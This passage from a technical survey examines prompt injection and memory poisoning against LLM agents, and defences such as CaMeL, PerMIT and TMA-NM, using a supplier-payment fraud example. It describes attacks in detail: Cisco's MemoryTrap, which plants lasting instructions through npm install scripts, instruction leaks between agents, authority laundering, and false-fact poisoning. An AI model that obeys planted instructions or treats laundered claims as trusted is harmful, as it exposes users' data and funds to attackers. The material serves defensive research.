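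Zhou and colleagues, who developed Language-Based Agent Control, compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. ELBA loosens the Dual LLM pattern. An agent can start a subagent inside an isolated computation, and the subagent may read untrusted text and still call tools. Each thing it reads lowers its privileges to those of the source, as under Biba's low-water-mark rule, and the tools check those privileges. The subagent's answer comes back as a labelled value that the main agent can pass on without reading. The ranges below cover four models:

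| Tasks completed, out of 21 | Policies on | Policies off |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA | 8–10 | 14–18 |
| CaMeL | 4–6 | 13–17 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute CaMeL's lower scores to its separation of planning from data. The results without policies only weakly support this. With its separation in place, CaMeL completed 61 of 84 tasks across all four models, and ELBA completed 64, though CaMeL fell further behind under attack. The large drop came when the policies were switched on. Because the two systems had different policies, ELBA's advantage with policies on may come from better rules as much as from a better architecture.

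Both systems resisted all the attacks even without policies, because the models ignored them. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a harsher test for ELBA. Whenever a subagent's input contained a planted instruction, they replaced its whole prompt with that input to simulate a complete takeover. ELBA resisted 425 to 621 of the 735 attacks without policies, depending on the model, and all 735 with them. However, adding policies reduced the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, because its agents query the model again as data arrives.

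### Isolated agents that talk to each other

Quarantine can also fail when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. The user asks the first agent, the orchestrator, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A third sends messages.

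The first two agents correctly handle the database text as a variable that neither planner reads. But the orchestrator then sends the third agent the message "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary. The third agent treats everything in that message as its user's request, so its planner reads the instruction planted in the summary and plans an email to the attacker as well.

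Each agent had followed its own rules, but the text that one quarantined as data became a trusted request when it passed to the other. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this with two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving planner reads the instructions but sees only variable names for the data. On their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the two channels. The 0.2% is weak evidence of safety, because the attack on the applicant database worked and an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. Agents complete fewer tasks with the second channel, though the drop is modest with the strongest models.

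### Release by a person

Deferred content eventually needs a decision. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with a way to ask the user for one. Its agent, Prudentia, sees the labels and policies and can plan around them. When Prudentia needs to read a hidden variable, it can ask the user to endorse the content. If the user agrees, the content becomes trusted and the conversation keeps its label.

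The agent can instead read the content without endorsement and ask the user to approve each consequential action afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks. One endorsement lets the agent do all ten, whereas separate approvals would interrupt the user ten times.

They measured how often each design would need a person on AgentDojo. The results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, were:

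| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, every consequential call needs approval | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, while their completion rates were similar. Prudentia needed no approvals on a second benchmark, which uses simulated websites, because the benchmark's tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, and the agent could do either without reading the post.

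People should make better decisions when they receive fewer approval requests. Willison warned in 2023 that people who have to approve everything will learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. He was also uneasy about approving low-risk actions automatically, since attackers look for whatever the risk score misses. The CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue as a limitation. Willison points out that fatigue affects careful people too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag.

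In their experiments, Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that broke a policy and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks, without having anyone make those decisions. The figures therefore show how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not how often that person would be fooled into approving an attack.

An endorsement also grants more than an approval does. Like a maintainer's thumbs-up on GitHub, it covers everything in the text, so an employee who endorses the supplier's email for its delivery dates also makes the new account number trusted. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket release for private information because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Whether to trust the account number also depends on the situation. For payments, a company should have people endorse a single value for a single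 use, even though they will get more requests.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest that such requests show the data's source and label, which an attacker can't change. For the supplier's email, the request might show that the number came from an unauthenticated sender and differs from the one in the register. It should also go to one of the two employees who keep the supplier records, not to whoever asked for the payment.

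The company also has to decide how to handle the supplier's invoices while the email is quarantined. If the assistant keeps paying the account in the register, an honest supplier that has closed that account won't get the money on time. But if it holds the payments, anyone who can send an email can delay them. Holding them is probably right when the mail system has authenticated the supplier's address. Otherwise, the assistant can keep paying the account in the register.

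## How stored content gains authority it never had

The assistant's note about the supplier contains a name and an account number but doesn't mention the email they came from. When the assistant reads the note three weeks later, the fraudster's claim looks like something the company already knows. *Authority laundering* occurs when a system starts treating low-authority content as if it had high authority. Memory makes this easy because saving content usually separates it from the evidence of its source.

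### What a saved note leaves behind

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, reduces an agent's memory to two operations. When session t ends, a write operation W combines the old memory with τₜ, the record of the session:

Mₜ = W(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t begins, a retrieval operation R selects context for the user's request xₜ:

cₜ = R(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The supplier's email is in the first session's record, but the payment session receives only what W kept and R selected. W may extract facts, reword them or merge them with older ones, and any of these steps can lose the sender's address.

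Saving content also delays its effect. *Hidden in Memory* describes sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory can lie dormant and then resurface in several later conversations. Such an attack doesn't necessarily weaken with time. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a stored email later makes an assistant send private data to an attacker. It found that, without defenses, the attack's success rate did not fall over as many as 100 harmless sessions.

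Checks on individual steps can miss attacks on an agent's memory. Hadis Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories against agents with memory, as the colleague describes in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The four kinds of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. The last two could pass evaluations of single steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The simulations don't measure how often attackers achieve this against deployed agents.

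Developers may misdiagnose the effect when it does appear. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Misattribution Gap* that developers tend to blame a misbehaving agent's model, and then test or retrain it. Retraining would not remove the stored supplier note.

### MemoryTrap

Cisco found a way to plant lasting instructions in Claude Code, and its researchers named it MemoryTrap. The attack starts with ordinary work:

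1. A user asks Claude Code to set up a project from a repository that contains the attacker's code.
2. Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves.
3. The package manager, npm, lets packages run scripts during installation. The attacker's script overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine. It also adds a hook, a command that Claude Code runs before every prompt and whose output goes into the model's context.
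4. The script changes the user's shell settings so that automatic memory comes back on at every launch, even if the user had turned it off.

The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these memory files into the system prompt, the highest-ranking part of the model's input. In a demonstration, the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, a kind of password for software. It recommended a source file the whole team would share, and gave no warning.

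Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, and version 2.1.50 of Claude Code removed user memories from the system prompt. A Cisco researcher calls this "the right fix for the path we found" in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, including scripts that run as the user, and that users must vet the software they install.

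Anthropic's position is partly reasonable, since a script with the user's permissions could do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory. But Claude Code gave the poisoned notes the authority of the system prompt only because of the folder they were in, and it had no record of who wrote them. The fix lowered the notes' authority, but a model may still follow false ones.

### Three ways to launder the supplier's note

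Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three routes by which untrusted content can gain authority. The supplier's account number could take any of them:

- *Self-summarisation.* The assistant reads the email and writes the number in a note of its own. The wording is now the assistant's, and the link to the email may have disappeared.
- *Echo through a trusted tool.* The assistant saves the number in a comments field in the accounting system. Later it looks up the supplier, and the number comes back from a tool that the company trusts.
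- *Manufactured corroboration.* The fraudster sends two more emails, one posing as the supplier's bank and one as its auditor. The assistant now has three notes that agree.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco uses the similar term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data so that an agent uses both as one input. He adds that companies often assume a stored memory is accurate because it is permanent.

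### Malleability and three theorems

Louck calls a defence *malleable* if these routes can raise a memory's authority. A defence D gives each memory item x one of three labels, with untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted. (This order puts trusted data at the top, the reverse of the order used for the join rule.) Let τ be any sequence of the three laundering steps. D is malleable if there is some x and some τ for which

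D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x)

and non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x) for every x and every τ.

The security condition is that no item of untrusted origin may authorise a consequential action, such as a payment, unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user freshly authorises that action. Louck then states three theorems about a small model of an agent's memory:

1. A gate that decides from an item's content, or from a derivation link that rewording can break, is malleable and can violate the condition. The counterexample has three steps: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it and act on it.
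2. If the system doesn't fix each item's origin at the moment of writing, the condition can fail.
3. A gate that ties authority to origin, and raises it only in the two permitted ways, is non-malleable and always satisfies the condition.

A program called a model checker verified these theorems by exploring every reachable state, 3,270 of them for the third theorem. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. Louck also used the checker to confirm that no single step from a state satisfying a somewhat stronger condition can break the original one. Extending the results to any number of memories and sessions depends on an argument by hand.

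The first theorem covers only the rules in the formal model, which let content through when it looks harmless or has no visible link to an untrusted source. The result is almost immediate for those rules, because the attacker can change everything the gate reads. It does not extend to every content filter, since one that refuses everything is perfectly secure. Louck's experiments include such a filter, a model that scores memories for malice. When it blocks at a score of 0, it stops every laundered attack but also every legitimate action. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies the record of origin as what the system has to keep out of the attacker's reach.

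### How TMA-NM binds authority to origin

Louck's own design is TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). A monitor outside the model applies it in three stages:

1. *At writing*, the monitor records the origin of each item from the channel it arrived on. Content from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions, the agent's own notes may only inform, and outside content has no authority to act.
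2. *When the agent derives something new*, the result inherits the lowest trust of its sources. If the monitor can't see inside a tool, it looks at what went in. It trusts the output only if the tool is on an approved list and every input was trusted.
3. *Before a consequential action*, the monitor takes the value that matters, such as an account number, and looks for untrusted memories behind it. If there are any, it requires two independent trusted confirmations or a single-use authorisation from the user.

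The authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and carries a timestamp and a number that the system never reuses. If anything changes the account number after the employee approves the payment, the authorisation becomes void. (TMA-NM also keeps a tamper-evident log of its verdicts.)

The supplier's number is now untrusted wherever the assistant finds it. The assistant's note is untrusted because it came from the email. The accounting system's answer is untrusted too, because the number was entered there from the email. The three matching notes don't count as confirmation, because they all have untrusted origins.

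The design rests on two conditions from earlier research on information flow. *Robust declassification* is about lowering a protection, which originally meant releasing a secret. In Louck's version, an attacker who influences only low-integrity data can't cause an untrusted memory to gain authority. *Transparent endorsement*, as Louck applies it, means that only a party with trust over the data may raise its integrity, so the data's own content can't raise it. Adding "[Bank-confirmed]" to the fraudster's email has no effect, because those words come from the same source as the rest of the email.

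Two sources count as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to different administrative domains and share no upstream source of data. The supplier register and an accounting system that copies from it would therefore count as one source. Louck tested how much this matters by letting an attacker control some of the trusted sources. When two confirmations were required, attacks using one compromised source never succeeded. Attacks using two compromised sources from the same domain succeeded 67% of the time against a monitor that only counted sources, and never against one that checked their domains. Attacks using two independent compromised sources also succeeded 67% of the time, but requiring a third confirmation stopped them.

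### Attack results and the author's baselines

Louck compared TMA-NM with four alternatives on eight models from six companies. The figures are percentages:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated legitimate actions allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content trust score | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
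| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Single-session information-flow control | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attacks on each route. It also blocked all 1,152 attempts when Louck reproduced four published poisoning attacks. It still worked when the agent used Mem0, a real memory product that rewrites what it stores. The rewriting did not remove the labels because the monitor keeps its own record of them.

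The failures of the other defences are harder to interpret, because Louck wrote the rules for all of them. The information-flow baseline treats everything in memory as trusted, so it performs exactly as if there were no defence. Jiang and colleagues point out that the baseline's failures don't show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail in the same way. The basic planner by Costa and colleagues, for example, stores labels with the notes, whereas the baseline shows what happens when a system discards them between sessions.

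The content baseline accepts a value if any memory supporting it looks harmless, or if two memories agree on it. Laundering creates these conditions. The lineage baseline checks for a link to an untrusted source and allows the action if it can't find one. In a test on three models, a stricter version that blocked actions whenever the link was unclear reduced the success rate of self-summarisation attacks from 78% to 0%. However, it still let through 74% of echoes from trusted tools, and it blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

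TMA-NM's zero mostly follows from its rules as well. The test harness supplied the correct origin of each memory, and the gate refused any value whose origin was untrusted. The models determined only how often an agent tried to do what the attacker wanted. The result is good evidence that the code implements the design, but it provides little evidence about how often a company would label its memories correctly.

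### What origin labels can miss

Louck's guarantees assume that the monitor knows the true channel of every write. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which content enters agents' memory, and the monitor has to cover them all. MemoryTrap bypassed the agent by editing files on disk. To resist such an attack, a company would have to keep both the memories and their labels where a script running as the user can't write. A helpful employee could also defeat the labels by copying the number from the fraudster's email into a request, since TMA-NM treats user input as trusted.

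The monitor must also work out which memory a value came from. It reads the account number directly from the payment call, but linking that number to the email is difficult if the model pieced it together from several places. *MemPoison* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that defences which check memories one at a time, as the agent writes them, admit records that look harmless but become harmful when retrieved together. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour. Origin labels would still mark every fragment as untrusted, but the assembled account number might not match any of them. Louck acknowledges this gap and says one of the supporting studies relied on text matching, which an attacker could evade.

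The guarantee does not cover the agent's answers. TMA-NM lets untrusted memories influence what the agent tells people, as long as the agent shows where those memories came from, and Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence. An employee who asks which account the supplier now uses may be given the fraudster's number. If the employee enters it in the register, the number will from then on come from a trusted tool.

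Legitimate changes are also hard to handle. When a supplier changes banks, the register still has the old account number and can't be used to confirm the new one, so only the bank is likely to be able to confirm it. TMA-NM then falls back on the user, who could be anyone in the finance team, not necessarily someone in charge of supplier records.

### PerMIT and the confirmation screen

PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues developed at AWS AI Labs and Stony Brook University, goes further and hides untrusted memories from the model that chooses actions. It extends the Dual LLM pattern across sessions. The supplier payment would go like this:

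1. The mailbox tool returns the emails. PerMIT stores them as untrusted and gives the protected model an opaque name for them, called a handle.
2. The protected model asks for a summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. PerMIT stores it as untrusted and returns another handle.
3. Three weeks later, an employee types a request to pay the supplier. The protected model asks memory for the account number and gets a handle, which would look the same if the search had found nothing.
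4. The protected model calls the payment tool with the handle. PerMIT pauses the call and displays the exact number, its source and the employee's request.
5. If the person or program at the gate rejects the number, the payment doesn't run. If they accept it, PerMIT makes a confirmed copy for use with the payment tool and leaves the original untrusted.

PerMIT also treats pasted text as untrusted, so an employee who pastes the number from the email would still see the confirmation screen, but one who retypes it would not.

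Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. *Action Integrity* covers tools that the company marks as sensitive. It says that every argument reaching such a tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool. *Reasoning Integrity* compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input, the same starting point, the same random choices and the same schedule, but different untrusted content:

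DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what was decided there, and Beh is the protected model's observable behaviour. If two versions of the supplier's email lead to the same screens and decisions, the protected model must behave the same way. This form of noninterference allows influence only through the display. It covers what TMA-NM leaves out, since a hidden memory can't bias an answer unless something about it appears on the screen.

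The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked both theorems for the system's single-user core, for runs of any length. The theorems assume that labels are correct and displays are faithful, and they don't cover what an attacker might learn from timing. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends it to be used with that tool, so the payment satisfies the theorem even if an employee accepts the fraudster's number.

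Confirmation also lasts longer than it does in TMA-NM. Once someone has confirmed an account number for the payment tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool without asking. The confirmation doesn't cover the call's other arguments, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent sending a different supplier's payment to that account. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation is safer for payments, although it requires more approvals.

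### PerMIT's tests and the work left to people

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, varying what served as the gate. Each cell gives a utility score, followed by the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Utility is a harmonic mean over seven capabilities, so it falls sharply if the agent loses any one of them.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
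| Ordinary retrieval, no defence | 82 / 0 | 67 / 10 | 54 / 80 | 99 / 20 |
| PerMIT, accepts everything | 96 / 0 | 91 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 86 / 0 |
| PerMIT, always decides correctly | 96 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 86 / 0 |
| PerMIT, the agent's model decides | 90 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 79 / 0 |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model decides | 77 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 80 / 0 |

Attacks rarely succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so much of the protection came from other parts of the system. The second model sometimes returned clean text or refused to pass on an attack, so the gate had nothing harmful to catch. The zero success rates are therefore weak evidence of how good the gate's decisions were. The benchmark also has only four test attacks for each of five topics, and zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate above 10%. Nobody has yet searched for attacks designed to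 fool the models at the gate.

A model at the gate might be worse at catching the supplier's email than Trojan Hippo's attacks, which send private data to a stranger's address and are suspicious for that reason alone. The email only contains a plausible account number for a supplier the employee asked to pay.

The burden on people is uncertain. On harmless tasks with three of the models, the agent called the gate 0.82 to 1.04 times per check, or about once per task. Models at the gate wrongly rejected 8% to 32% of those calls, depending on the combination. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how long people would take to decide or how often they would be fooled.

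One proposal is to reduce the work by sharing confirmations between users. Once enough different users have confirmed a stored item for a tool, others can use it without confirming it themselves. If someone rejects the item, a panel of later users settles the dispute. In a simulation of 120 users, sharing reduced the approvals required of each user by an average of 2.36, or 38%.

A poisoned item can be accepted if enough reviewers make the same mistake. In Jiang and colleagues' example, each honest reviewer catches a poisoned item 60% of the time, and an item needs ten confirmations. The attacker supplies two, so eight honest reviewers would all have to miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The attacker could also win over a panel of 31, with a probability of about 0.83%. The attacker's total chance of success is therefore about 0.9% per attempt, and requiring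 more confirmations can't bring it below the panel's 0.83%. The calculation assumes that reviewers err independently, but many agents running the same model may well make the same mistake, which would raise the risk.

### Acting on what the agent has learned

Inherited distrust can cause label creep, in which more and more of an agent's notes are marked untrusted. An agent that works with outside email for years will build most of its notes from untrusted sources, and could end up unable to act on what it has learned without asking.

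Louck's experiments suggest that an agent defended by TMA-NM completes fewer tasks unless it has a way to restore trust. TMA-NM stopped every attack with or without trusted confirmation, but the agent completed 96% of tasks with it, as many as an undefended agent, and 77% without it. However, the tests supplied the confirming sources. Louck says nobody knows how often two independent sources exist for routine work, and a person has to decide when they don't.

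The two designs also restrict different kinds of learning. TMA-NM checks the value that an action depends on, so an agent can freely use a lesson such as "this supplier often sends duplicate invoices", but a false lesson can also affect which actions the agent takes. PerMIT withholds a lesson from the protected model until someone confirms it, which is safer but makes learning slower.

There is some evidence on what such caution costs. In PerMIT's largest test, communities of 90 agents built shared knowledge about telecom support tasks, with models making all the decisions. The figures are average scores for agents on new tasks:

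| Model | No shared knowledge | All shared knowledge | Only confirmed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.882 | 0.799 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.885 |
| GLM-5 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.969 |

Agents given confirmed knowledge did better than agents given none, but worse than agents given everything. The researchers didn't test whether the gap between confirmed knowledge and everything was more than chance, and the unfiltered collections were larger. None of the 12 hostile entries they submitted was confirmed. On banking tasks, where the agents could already look up most of what they needed, shared knowledge made no detectable difference.

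Less work has been done on revoking a memory's authority. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers and found the literature weak on protecting the integrity of persistent memory and on revoking permissions. In PerMIT, a dispute suspends an item's shared status, but users who have already confirmed the item keep their own permission to use it. An employee who approved the fraudster's number would have to delete the confirmed copy to revoke that permission.

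The finance assistant avoids much of the difficulty if it never takes account numbers from its notes. A note could record that the supplier claims to have changed banks and that an employee needs to check. The assistant could then raise the question before the next payment, while still taking the account number from the register.

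## False statements that contain no instruction

A stranger's text can affect an agent by giving it an order or a false belief, meaning a false statement that the agent treats as fact when it answers or acts. "Forward this file to me" is an order. "Our account number has changed" is only a statement, but an agent that believes it may send money to the wrong place. Most defences against prompt injection deal with orders, but an agent that ignores every order in its mail can still believe everything else in it.

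### Obeying text and believing it

CaMeL's policies can keep the fraudster's account number out of a payment. They don't help when the user asks the agent to look something up in outside text, because the agent then has to use the information in that text. False statements can also affect which branch of a plan the agent follows, which Peters-Gill and colleagues accept as a limit of their multi-agent version of CaMeL.

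*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0% against CaMeL without data-flow policies and 23.1% with them. Some of these attacks forged the marks that separate records, which led the quarantined model to extract the wrong values. The rates may therefore not apply to false statements without forged marks.

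False statements can mislead deployed systems even when they contain no instructions. According to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, including that he was a champion hot dog eater among technology journalists, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true. Gizmodo later found that Google no longer repeated the hot dog claim and that ChatGPT seemed to have stopped too, but correcting one well-known false claim doesn't prevent these systems from repeating others.

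An agent can also save a false statement to its memory. Dash and colleagues describe a document stating that re-entering WiFi credentials at a certain web address is standard procedure. An agent that saves useful facts about the network may store this as policy. In another of their attacks, a document repeats one claim in several wordings so that the agent treats it as important when summarizing.

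### A memory with 1.2% false statements

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how much damage such statements do. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which makes Aegis, the open-source memory system tested. The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the evidence for each question is hidden in about 50 chat sessions. Aegis stores each exchange as one memory and retrieves the 15 that rank highest for a question. A reader model must answer from those alone, or say that they don't contain the answer. Without an attack, the reader model answered 85% of the 120 test questions correctly.

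For each question, another model then wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that state it. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchange gives the number as 15. The exchanges contain no instructions, and nobody tuned them against the retrieval system. They do reuse the question's wording, because Karunanidhi assumes the attacker knows what people will ask. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the collection.

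Accuracy fell to 0.300. For every question, all three false memories were among the 15 retrieved, and one of them ranked first. The attack was more concentrated than one would expect from the 1.2% figure, because it included a false answer to every question. It would do less damage if the attacker had to guess the questions, and probably more if the attacker refined the wording.

Before storing anything, Aegis checks its format, searches it for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for known injection phrases, and has a model classify content from untrusted channels. This screening flagged 83.2% of indirect injections from InjecAgent but refused none of the 360 false memories.

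The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because one counts flagged items and the other counts refused items, and the classifier can flag an item without refusing it. Karunanidhi also pairs the 0.832 with a false alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text that contains suspicious words, but that rate is for the screening without its classifier. The full version's rate was 3.5%. Much of the success on injections came from the search for secrets, which caught 155 of 250 attacks because they contained strings that looked like credentials.

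None of this accounts for the zero. The false memory about playlists differs from a true one only in the number, so a filter could catch it only if it already had the correct number. A better filter of the same kind would have the same problem. A filter with access to reliable records could do better, but only for facts in those records.

### Weighing origin against similarity

If Aegis can't keep false memories out, it can still rank them lower. It gives each memory m a score for the question q:

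score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + other terms

Here sim measures how similar the memory is to the question, and τ is a trust value for the channel the memory came through. Genuine conversation had a trust value of 0.7 in the test, and the poison had 0. With the other terms equal, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 · w_t / w_s

This margin depends only on the ratio of the two weights:

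| | Default setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity weight, w_s | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Trust weight, w_t | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Penalty for untrusted memories, 0.7 · w_t | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| Margin | 0.175 | 0.544 |

Copying the question's wording gave the poison an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. That is well above 0.175, so the default setting should have done almost nothing. The results agree:

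| Memory | Accuracy | Poison as a share of retrieved memories | Questions with poison ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, trust ignored | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, default setting | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, stronger setting | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

Karunanidhi had chosen the default by intuition and reports the failure as a negative result about the company's own product. The stronger setting helps because its margin of 0.544 exceeds 0.32, but it penalizes untrusted memories very heavily. Similarity can contribute at most 0.45 to a score, and an untrusted memory loses 0.245. A trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.225 for similarity and 0.245 for trust, and its total of 0.470 beats the 0.450 of an untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly.

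Karunanidhi slightly overstates the result in concluding that the stronger setting excludes untrusted memories altogether. An untrusted memory drops off the list only if 15 trusted ones rank above it, and some poisoned memories still made the list in this test. But each question had a history of about 250 exchanges, so 15 reasonably similar ones wouldn't be hard to find.

### When the true evidence is untrusted

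Only the poison was labeled untrusted in that test, so the label alone identified it. Karunanidhi therefore built two more collections. Corpus M contained the same poison, but 18.7% of its memories were harmless ones labeled untrusted. These harmless memories made up about 94% of those labeled untrusted, but none contained evidence for an answer. Corpus N had no poison, but the exchanges containing the answers were labeled untrusted.

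| | Accuracy, trust ignored | Accuracy, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus M: poison added, true evidence trusted | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| Corpus N: no poison, true evidence untrusted | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

In Corpus M, the penalty removed the poison from first place and kept all the evidence. It also removed the harmless untrusted memories, which were no use for these questions, so Karunanidhi regards 0.7000 as an upper bound on the benefit. But those memories had filled only 6.56% of the retrieved places, so removing them seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.7000 here and 0.475 in the earlier test, which used the same weights.

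In Corpus N, the same penalty pushed out the evidence for all 120 questions. The reader got five of them right, compared with 103 when Aegis ignored trust. Karunanidhi had predicted this drop from the margin before running the test. Few real memories would be this extreme, but if a system fails every question whose evidence is untrusted, then having 10% untrusted evidence would make it fail about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

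Karunanidhi argues that no trust weight would work, because an attacker can raise a memory's similarity by about as much as ordinary memories differ in similarity. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the collapse, since the experiments cover two settings of one system and one method of measuring similarity. A margin of 0.35, for example, would have defeated this poison and might have kept some of the true evidence. But it would fail against an attacker who found better wording, and a company couldn't know in advance how much better that wording would be.

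### Reserved places

Karunanidhi proposes a quota instead of a penalty. Untrusted memories could fill only a limited number of the retrieved places, but some places would always be open to them. Untrusted memories couldn't exceed the limit through similar wording, and true evidence labeled untrusted could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this.

The effect of a quota would depend heavily on its size. The poison in the first test took three of the 15 places, so a limit of three untrusted memories would have changed nothing. With a limit of one, the reader would have seen one false memory and up to 14 trusted ones. But poison written to match the question would probably displace a true untrusted memory from that one place, so a quota protects true untrusted memories much better against cautious labelling than against an attacker. It also relies on labels that laundering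 can change.

### Trust capped by provenance

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a memory called Nous that stores probabilities instead of statements. For a supplier's account number, it would hold a probability for each number anyone has given. Every new statement shifts the probabilities according to its reliability r, which is the lower of two scores:

r = min(provenance, content)

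The provenance score depends on the channel, and the content score depends on how confidently the speaker states the claim. Confidence alone would be a poor guide, because an attacker can write "confirmed" and "verified". Singh's scoring model gave false statements in that style an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. The cap prevents confident wording from raising a statement's score above that of its channel.

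If there are two possible values, each statement multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r), where r is the score of the channel it came through. At r = 0.5 the statement has no effect, and at r = 0.2 it divides the odds by four. Repeating a claim through a distrusted channel therefore lowers the probability Nous assigns to it. In a simulation, four trusted statements supported the true value, and up to 50 statements from a channel with a score of 0.2 supported a false one. The attack never succeeded against Nous, but it always succeeded against a memory that kept the latest value and against one that scored reliability from wording alone. Against a memory that took a majority vote, it failed with one or three false statements and always succeeded with 10 or 50.

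Singh reports that this protection holds for channels scored up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. The formula suggests that the limit also depends on the number of possible values, n, because the break-even score is 1/n. With six possible values, repetition would work in the attacker's favour even at a score of 0.2. The cap might therefore fail if an attacker could plant several different false account numbers and then keep repeating one. The simulation doesn't test this because it uses only one false value.

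The cap also works against true corrections. When these came through a channel scored 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the test with the most conflicting statements. If there were only two possible account numbers, a supplier's genuine email about a new account would make Nous more confident in the old one. But being unable to verify a sender is no reason to think their statement is false. With a score of 0.5, the email would have no effect.

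All of these tests used synthetic data, and Singh supplied the channel scores. Passing the poison through a trusted tool raised the attack's success rate back to 100% unless the label stayed attached to the content. Singh describes the tracking this requires but hasn't built it.

### Storing the claim and the claimant

An agent can also store a claim in memory without deciding whether it is true, by recording who made it. For example, it can store "the sender of this email claims that the supplier's account number is X" instead of "the supplier's account number is X". The stored sentence is true even if the email is fraudulent.

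*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared memory designs on invented users with weeks of chats and emails. One design is a graph, a network of linked people and things, in which anything a third party says is stored only as a claim linked to whoever made it. The test included 14 planted questions, each asked three times, that checked whether an agent would repeat a claim from a hostile email as fact. The graph produced no failures. Two designs that rewrite what they read as plain text each failed on two of the 14 questions.

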